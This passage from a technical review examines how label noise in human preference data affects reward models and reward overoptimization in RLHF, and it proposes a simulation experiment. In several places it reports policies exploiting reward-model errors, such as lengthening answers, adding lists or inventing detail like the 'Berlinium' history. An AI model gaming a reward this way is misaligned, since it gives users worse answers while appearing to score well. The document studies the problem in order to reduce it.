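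Collecting more detailed labels avoids some of the guesswork. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use labels with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In their model, an annotator grades one answer at least $k$ steps better with probability $\sigma(m-\zeta_k)$, where $m$ is the margin and the $\zeta_k$ are learned thresholds. Grades provide direct evidence about the size of a margin, which deterministic yes-or-no labels lack.

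On the RewardBench test pairs, a Llama model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. Its average error was also 87% smaller, but that figure is based on raw scores, so a model could reduce it by shrinking all its scores without choosing any answer differently. Compared with other methods that use grades, the method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

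Shifting every label by one grade made little difference, since the thresholds could adjust. Replacing 25% of labels with random grades did little harm either, but this would reverse only about 11% of labels, because three of the seven grades favor the wrong answer.

| Study | Correction | What the researchers measured | Gold reward as optimization increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Debiased loss | Gold reward, win rate | At five points, on an easy task |
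| Nishimori and colleagues | Symmetric losses | Accuracy, win rate | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reversing and smoothing | Accuracy, KL divergence, GPT-4's judgments | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Damped loss and filtering | Win rate | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Optimal transport | Held-out error, safety scores | No |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Graded labels | Accuracy, size of errors | No |

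There is decent evidence that some of these corrections produce more accurate reward models and better final policies under added noise. It is unknown whether they raise the peak gold reward or delay its decline. A developer could test this with little compute by training corrected proxies on flipped labels and using each one for best-of-n selection from the same pool of answers.

### Repeated labels or new pairs

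Asking several people about the same pair reduces random errors without any model of the noise. A majority vote of three cuts a 25% flip rate to 15.6%. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent is the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

Averaging three ratings that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.75 if the raters' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three ratings has a reliability of only 0.60, and more ratings cannot raise it above 0.67.

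Keeping only the majority vote discards information. If one annotator prefers A with probability $p$, the majority of three prefers A with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, which changes 1.5 times as fast as $p$ near a tie. Information scales with the square of that rate, so near a tie the vote carries as much information as 2.25 single labels, although the developer paid for three. Training on all three labels separately keeps all the information.

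Even then, labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling old ones. With 30,000 labels, a developer can label 10,000 pairs three times each or 30,000 pairs once. When the answers in each pair are nearly tied, both datasets contain about the same information about a reward that depends on shared features, but the second covers three times as many answers. Wider coverage should also protect against overoptimization if random noise does the most harm among answers that annotators rarely compared.

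The most important choice is which answers get the extra labels. In the example with 100 rare kinds of answer, raising the number of comparisons per kind from 10 to 30 lowers the chance that a bad kind outscores the good one from 99% to about 5%. That takes 2,000 extra labels, and adding them to the common kind instead would not have lowered the chance. It makes little difference whether the extra labels repeat existing pairs or cover new ones, as long as they involve the rare kinds.

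Repeated labels are still needed to measure how often annotators agree and to identify careless annotators. A test set also needs several votes per pair for its accuracy figures to mean much. A sensible plan would be to collect repeated labels for a few thousand randomly chosen pairs and label the rest once.

### Stretching margins and shrinking scores

Statisticians use reliability, λ, to correct numbers in opposite directions, depending on the question. Dividing a flattened slope by λ restores its scale, and the debiased loss does something similar for margins. Regression calibration instead multiplies a score's distance from the average by λ, which gives the best guess about a single answer. This is the right calculation for choosing among answers. A developer might need both corrections, first to undo the compression that flipped labels caused in training, and then to shrink each score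 according to its remaining sampling error.

Shrinkage changes the ranking only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the average score across all answers is 0, one answer scores 3 with a reliability of 0.5, and another scores 2 with a reliability of 0.9. Their expected true rewards are 1.5 and 1.8, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice.

Shrinkage fixes the example that the corrected losses couldn't. Suppose the developer knows the flip rate and assumes, before seeing any labels, that margins over the reference answer are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rare kind of answer that won 7 of its 10 comparisons then has an expected margin of about 0.6, compared with 2.2 under the debiased loss. If it had won all 10, its expected margin would still be only 1.3. The common kind has thousands of comparisons, so its estimate stays close to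 2, and no rare kind can outscore it.

### A proxy that can't be overoptimized on average

Aouad and colleagues use a general version of this idea in one of their proofs. Let $T$ be the preference data, $x$ the prompt and $R(y)$ the gold reward of answer $y$, and suppose the proxy is the posterior mean, $\hat r(y)=E[R(y)\mid T]$. This is the average gold reward that the answer could have, given everything in the data. If a policy π chooses an answer $Y$ using only the data and the prompt, then

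$$E[R(Y)]=E\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid T,x)\,E[R(y)\mid T]\Big]=E[\hat r(Y)]$$

Given the data, the policy's choice provides no further information about the gold reward, so each $R(y)$ can be replaced by its posterior mean. Expected proxy reward and expected gold reward are then equal for every such policy, however strongly it optimizes, so any change that raises the first raises the second by the same amount. This holds at any level of label noise, since more noise only pulls the posterior means toward the average and leaves less to gain.

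The result depends on demanding assumptions. The proxy must be the exact posterior mean, which requires the right prior for the gold rewards and an accurate model of annotator mistakes. If annotators favor length and the noise model omits this, the proxy overrates long answers and the equality fails. The prompts must also be unrelated to the rewards and the labels. Users who seek out prompts on which the reward model is wrong would violate this assumption. In Aouad and colleagues' setup, the choice of which pairs to label also must not depend on the gold rewards.

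The equality also holds only on average over the possible gold rewards and datasets. With any one dataset, gold reward can fall below proxy reward, or decline as optimization increases, but cases where gold reward is higher than predicted offset these.

Ordinary training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, rather than posterior means. For rarely compared answers, these scores can be far more extreme than the evidence justifies. A developer can check how far a proxy is from the ideal by collecting new judgments of optimized answers and comparing the predicted gain with the actual gain at several values of n.

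### Errors that ensembles miss

Developers can't count how many comparisons a neural network was trained on for each "kind" of answer, so they need another way to tell which scores are unreliable. They commonly train several reward models and treat the models' disagreement as an estimate of error. Pessimistic methods then penalize disagreement, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean or by using the lowest score. If the mean score were a correct posterior mean, this penalty would only reduce reward on average. It is useful as protection against estimates that are too optimistic.

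In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models trained on human preference data vary with the random seed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds. On held-out summary comparisons, the accuracy of the 25 reward models at each size varied by less than a percentage point. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

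The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the scores' zero points undetermined, so the lowest or median score would have been meaningless without a correction. Before combining scores, the researchers set the zero points by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did best. With the largest models and best-of-n, averaging the scores of five such models gave summaries that an 11-billion-parameter T5 judge preferred to the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Averaging the scores worked about as well as more pessimistic ways of combining them.

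The team also tested for overoptimization directly by measuring the reward the larger model assigned at different KL divergences after reinforcement learning. This reward fell most often when the policy had optimized a single reward model, less often but still in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and least often with pretraining ensembles. Because the larger model had learned from the same preference data, the team repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, and found more declines. These results are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who used simulated labels.

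Some errors appeared in every member:

- When the policy optimized for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for three of the five members, and for the ensemble as well.
- Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

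Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but not for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Shared labels would have a similar effect. All five members learned from the same annotators' choices, so if those annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, every member would learn that preference and differences between their scores would not reveal it.

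Agreement among ensemble members can be misleading because it can hide errors they share. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, half shared by all members and half independent. Averaging five members reduces the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the shared part at 0.5. Disagreement between members reflects only the independent part, so if true reward has a variance of 1, the ensemble seems to have a reliability of 0.91, but its actual reliability is 0.63. A pessimistic rule based on disagreement would therefore be far too mild, and optimization would concentrate on the shared errors, which the rule doesn't penalize.

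Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that give one network several output layers, train small add-on modules instead of whole models, or average the parameters of several reward models into one. However, ensemble members that share most of a network probably also share more of their errors. Averaging parameters leaves a single model with one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

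To catch errors caused by random label flips, each reward model in an ensemble should learn from a different set of labels. If the sets didn't overlap, each model would have less data. Using different sets also wouldn't catch a bias that all the annotators share.

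## What simulated label noise must reproduce

Simulated labels can show what human label noise does only if the simulated errors resemble human ones. Matching the overall flip rate isn't enough, because two simulators with the same rate can mislabel different pairs and favor different answers. None of the common simulators resembles human annotators in every way that matters. Some are still good enough for comparing training methods, but studying how noise affects overoptimization requires a closer match.

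### Three simulators that are wrong 25% of the time

Three kinds of label noise can produce the same 25% error rate. Suppose the true margins between paired answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.66, and the answers also differ in length, independently of quality. Uniform flips reverse a random quarter of the correct labels. At these margins, Bradley–Terry sampling also contradicts the true reward 25% of the time. So does a biased teacher that always prefers the answer with the higher sum of quality and length, if quality and length vary equally.

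| | Uniform flips | Bradley–Terry sampling | Biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on the closest quarter of pairs | 25% | 44% | 44% |
| Errors on the second quarter | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Errors on the third quarter | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Errors on the widest quarter | 25% | 7% | 6% |
| Errors when the worse answer is longer | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Errors when the better answer is longer | 25% | 25% | 0% |
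| Two labels on the same pair agree | 63% | 66% | 100% |

Bradley–Terry sampling and the biased teacher are almost identical in the first four rows, so a researcher who checked only the flip rate and its dependence on the margin couldn't tell them apart. More labels would average out the Bradley–Terry errors but not the teacher's, which all favor longer answers.

### The requirements

Each requirement below guards against a particular wrong conclusion. The first six concern the simulated annotators, and the last two the experimental design.

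| What to match | Wrong conclusion if it doesn't match |
|---|---|
| Overall disagreement | With too little noise, heavy optimization looks safe. With too much, noise gets the blame for declines that human labels wouldn't cause. |
| More errors on close pairs | Noise seems to compress large margins more than it does, and losses designed for uniform flips look too good. |
| One person's inconsistency versus differences between people | Extra votes seem to recover a single true preference, even where people want different things. |
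| Errors that favor certain features | Collecting more labels seems to cure overoptimization. |
| Errors that annotators share | Majority votes and large annotator pools look more reliable than they are. |
| Judgments of the unusual answers that optimization produces | Quality seems to keep rising because simulated judges miss faults that people would notice. |
| An evaluator without the training labels' errors | A learned bias counts as an improvement. |
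| Equal information in the noisy and clean data | Harm from having less usable data counts as harm from noise. |

The right amount of disagreement to simulate depends on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 33% under the independent-error formula. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators, who compared responses to instructions, agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies 16%. A flip rate of 25% for both tasks would be too low for the arguments and too high for the responses to instructions.

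Overall agreement is also weak evidence of which pairs people find hard. In AlpacaFarm, the GPT-4 prompt matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and all errors were random, the flip rates implied by AlpacaFarm's disagreement figures would predict a match of about 77%. The shortfall might mean that GPT-4's preferences consistently differ from the crowdworkers'. It could also arise without any bias if crowdworkers all agree on 30% of pairs and choose at random on the other 70%. They would then differ from one another's majority vote 35% of the time, as they did, and an unbiased GPT-4 would match that vote 65% of the time. Several labels per pair from the same people would help decide between these explanations. If the second is right, flipping labels at the same rate on every pair would simulate the noise poorly.

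### How well language models imitate human disagreement

A pool of prompted models seems to disagree about roughly the same items that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders in 14 studies that sorted texts into categories. Models disagreed with people, and with each other, much more often on texts that divided the human coders. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model was more likely to choose an argument when more people preferred it, with a correlation of 0.49. Both results suggest that a pool's errors depend on an item's difficulty, as human errors probably do.

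The amount and type of disagreement are less realistic. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models were generally poor at predicting human disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, concludes that models' judgments understate human disagreement, and that the results of asking a model to play different people depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

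Individual models are also much too consistent. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), one model labeled 1,000 texts twice with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between the two sets of labels, compared with 0.80 between two different models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their preference judgments after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time. The tasks differ, but the gap is large. Dubois and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1.0 to make each simulated annotator less consistent, but still found that most of the variation in their pool came from the choice of underlying model. They randomly flipped some labels to imitate a person's inconsistency.

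A large pool of models may contain few independent opinions. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges of preference data were worth 3.51, and that neither the model family, the prompt style nor the training seed explained the shared errors. With correlations like these, the 13 annotators in AlpacaFarm would be worth between two and four.

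Both studies count a vote as an error when it contradicts a reference label. Wrong reference labels would make good judges appear to err together, so the true correlations may be lower than the measured ones. It is also unclear whether the pools share more errors than people do.

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators were fairly close to its crowdworkers in their preferences for length and formatting. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Crowdworkers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. These aren't error rates, since the longer answer may be better. But *DeDPO* (2026) found identifiable patterns in how a model's preferences between images differed from people's, and it treats the difference as systematic bias instead of random flips.

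The size of such a bias is hard to determine from agreement alone. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a model judge agreed with 68% of 155,577 human labels from Chatbot Arena. The judge was wrong 32% of the time if the human labels were all correct, but only 14% of the time if a random quarter of them were wrong, independently of the judge's errors. The researchers also obtained 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity, a source of errors that the common simulators leave out.

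### Judging answers that optimization produces

Researchers usually compare simulated and human annotators on ordinary answers, but overoptimization depends on unusual ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this shift from ordinary to unusual answers as a problem with preference data and recommends collecting new labels as training proceeds.

Dubois and colleagues asked their models "Who made Berlin?" Before optimization, the model answered in one sentence that the German people had. After PPO on simulated labels, it described tribes arriving in 2300 BC and a Roman conquest that renamed the city "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also made mistakes, such as calling Otto von Bismarck a mayor, but its answer was shorter and less fanciful. A judge that rewards detail and doesn't check facts could score the Berlinium answer highly, even if the judge agrees well with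 people about ordinary answers.

After 80 steps of PPO, answers averaged 863 characters with simulated labels and 624 with human ones. This can't show that simulated labels caused the difference, because the KL penalty was 0.002 in the simulation and 0.02 with human labels, which gave the simulated run more freedom to move away from the original model. A better test would have both people and simulated annotators compare ordinary answers with best-of-n answers at several values of n.

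### A teacher with a built-in bias

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, simulate shared errors by giving the annotator the wrong reward. Answers have 20 numerical features $x$, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $w^\top x$. The biased teacher prefers whichever answer has the higher value of

$$(w + \mu v)^\top x$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and μ sets the size of the bias. If the features are spread equally in all directions and $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, the teacher ranks a fraction $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\mu/\lVert w\rVert)$ of pairs wrongly. A bias half as large as the true weights reverses 15% of labels, and an equally large one reverses 25%, as in the table of three simulators. Unlike uniform flips, these errors all push the learned reward in the same direction.

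The experiment combined 5,000 teacher labels with 50 labels from simulated humans, and varied μ from 0 to 1. It tested a training method that relies mostly on the teacher when the teacher is accurate and gives the human labels more weight as the bias grows. With accurate teachers, the method did almost as well as training on the teacher's labels alone, and its accuracy declined smoothly as the bias grew.

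They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on real preference data in which 5% of the labels came from people and a smaller reward model supplied the rest. They report that the smaller models' disagreements with people were concentrated on features such as verbosity and formatting. The table shows accuracy on held-out human labels.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | Adaptive method |
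|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simply pooling the labels helped with the better teachers and hurt with the worse ones. The adaptive method's results are harder to interpret. It did better with the 74% teacher than with the 82% one, and it gained 5 percentage points from an untrained teacher, whose labels agree with people no more often than chance. Such labels should add almost nothing, so differences of a few points in this table may have other causes.

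Frankel and colleagues measured accuracy rather than how gold reward changes with increasing optimization, so their results don't show whether a biased teacher makes gold reward decline earlier. Their simulator could be used to test this, though it has only one bias and its teacher never contradicts itself. Adding random label flips and a different $v$ for each annotator would make it more realistic.

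### How the common simulators compare

The table scores each label source on the requirements it can meet by itself.

| | Deterministic gold labels | Uniform flips | Bradley–Terry sampling | Pool of prompted models | Pool plus flips | Biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall disagreement | None | Adjustable | Adjustable | Too low in AlpacaFarm | Adjustable, too high in AlpacaFarm | None |
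| More errors on close pairs | No errors | No | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Inconsistency and individual differences | Neither | Inconsistency only | Inconsistency only | Mostly differences between models | Both, in untested proportions | Neither |
| Errors tied to features | No | No | No | Yes, but maybe not the human ones | Yes, but maybe not the human ones | Yes, one chosen bias |
| Errors shared by annotators | No | No | No | Yes, possibly too many | Yes, less visible among the flips | Yes, all of them |
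| Evaluator without the labels' errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if the pool is the judge | Removes the flips only | Yes, the true reward |

I have left out two requirements, labeling the same unusual answers as people do and matching the amount of information, because they depend on the experiment rather than on which of these sources researchers use.

Bradley–Terry sampling is the best simple choice for studying random errors, and the biased teacher is the best for studying shared ones. A pool with added flips meets the most requirements, but its errors are hard to interpret because nobody knows the pool's true reward or how much of its disagreement comes from each cause.

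### Whether matching the human curve is enough

Dubois and colleagues validated their simulator partly by showing that its win rates rose and then fell under optimization, as they did with human labels. This test is more demanding than label agreement because it covers the whole process, from labels to the optimized model's answers. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well as another person did, but it did not reproduce the rise and fall.

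Different causes could produce the same overoptimization curve. More label flips, fewer labels, a smaller proxy reward model or a shared bias can each make the peak come earlier. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula has only two coefficients, so a simulator with two adjustable settings could often match a human curve even if its errors were unrealistic. Dubois and colleagues also chose their flip rate because it produced a decline.

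The same problem appears in individual labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that different reward means and variances can produce identical preference probabilities. For example, if rewards follow normal distributions, people prefer one answer 70% of the time when its average reward is 0.52 higher and the variance of the difference is 1, or when its average is 1.05 higher and the variance is 4.

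A simulator built to compare training methods may not need to reproduce the true cause of label noise, as long as it reliably identifies the method that works best with human labels. AlpacaFarm's rankings of methods and models had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings based on human labels and judges, or 0.94 when counting only the models the researchers trained themselves.

This evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because only four of the systems with human results had learned from preference labels: PPO, best-of-1,024, a model fine-tuned on best-of-n answers, and one fine-tuned on the preferred answers. The simulator ranked all four correctly, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. With GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but PPO looked better with human labels. Even a simulator meant only for ranking therefore has to include whatever makes heavy optimization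 fail.

Rankings are also less likely to carry over when the methods being compared are remedies for noise. In Frankel and colleagues' tests with uniform flips, pooling all the labels was competitive when 5% of the teacher's labels were wrong but fell behind when 20% were. The type of error can matter as much as the rate, since uniform flips favor a loss designed to correct them.

Matching the human curve is reasonable validation for a simulator used to compare general training methods, provided that the human comparison includes several similar methods. It isn't enough to determine what causes overoptimization, because random errors and a shared bias can produce the same curve. A better test is whether the simulator predicts the effect of a change, such as quadrupling the number of labels, which should help much more with random errors than with a shared bias.

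### A simulator with separate controls

One formula can produce most of the required errors. Let annotator $j$ prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P_j = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(s\,[\Delta r + (b+u_j)\,\Delta f]\big)$$

where $\Delta r$ and $\Delta f$ are the differences in true reward and in a feature such as length. The rate of random flips is ε, and $s$ sets how consistently annotators follow the margin. The shared bias is $b$, and $u_j$ is the annotator's own taste for the feature, which averages zero across annotators.

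Human data can help set each control. The error rate on very clear pairs indicates ε, and how quickly disagreement grows as pairs get closer in quality indicates $s$. If people agree with their own earlier labels more often than with other people's, the difference indicates how much $u_j$ varies. Labels alone aren't enough to estimate the shared bias $b$, which also requires pairs whose relative quality is known, such as answers that differ in length but are equally correct.

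Few datasets contain all of this. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that HH-RLHF drew on about 115 annotators but doesn't record who gave each label. Community Alignment, which has 3,196 annotators, and PRISM include information about annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating items in later sessions, rewording equivalent items and randomizing their order. Rewording and reordering would reveal errors that the formula omits, such as a habit of choosing the first answer.

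### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies several factors in every combination, so that researchers can separate their effects. This one would use the formula above and start from baseline labels with no random flips and no bias, with $s$ high enough that only 5% contradict the gold reward. It would then vary three things:

- The total flip rate would be 15%, 25% or 35%.
- The extra errors would come from raising ε, lowering $s$ or raising $b$.
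- The dataset would have 20,000 or 80,000 labels.

These 18 combinations need baseline datasets with matching information. Researchers could train baseline proxies on eight dataset sizes. For each noisy condition, they could then interpolate to the size that gives the same loss on clean held-out pairs after rescaling the scores. With 20 seeds for each of the 18 combinations and eight baseline sizes, each seed with its own pairs and label errors, this would take 520 small proxies. The noisy and baseline proxies should start from the same initial models and select from the same pool of answers, as in the comparison by Aouad and colleagues.

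The gold reward must eventually penalize the feature that the shared bias favors, or optimizing for that feature couldn't lower quality. If the gold model always favors longer answers, researchers can subtract a penalty for excessive length, since they define true quality in a simulation. The gold model also must not learn from the noisy labels, which would happen in a design like Wu's if the original labels were already biased.

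The main measurements would be the height of the gold reward's peak, the n at which it occurs, and the loss by n = 12,500. Researchers should also measure the correlation between proxy reward and length within each prompt, and check whether proxies from different seeds overrate the same answers. The hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Compared with baseline proxies that have the same held-out loss | With 80,000 labels instead of 20,000 | Answers overrated by different seeds |
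|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only removes information | Same curve for all three types of error | Curves still match | No more alike than for baseline proxies |
| Random errors do extra harm on rarely compared answers | Lower or earlier peak when ε is higher or $s$ is lower | Gap shrinks | No more alike than for baseline proxies |
| Random errors leave mostly easy features learnable | Earlier peak and a stronger link between score and length, even with $b = 0$ | Gap shrinks | More alike, despite independent errors |
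| Shared bias does most of the harm | Lower or earlier peak mainly when $b$ is higher | Gap remains | More alike |

More than one hypothesis could be true. To compare the effects of the amount of noise and its structure, researchers could check whether the peak changes more between flip rates of 15% and 35% or among the three types of error at 25%. A shared bias that reverses 35% of labels would have to be nearly twice as large as the variation in quality, so the results at 15% are probably more relevant to real annotators.

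The last step would be to collect human labels on 20,000 of the same pairs, with some pairs labeled twice by the same person and others labeled by several people. Researchers could use these labels to set the simulator's parameters, then record its predictions for a dataset of 80,000 pairs before collecting labels for the other 60,000. People should also judge the answers selected at several values of n, because the gold model may miss faults that they would notice.
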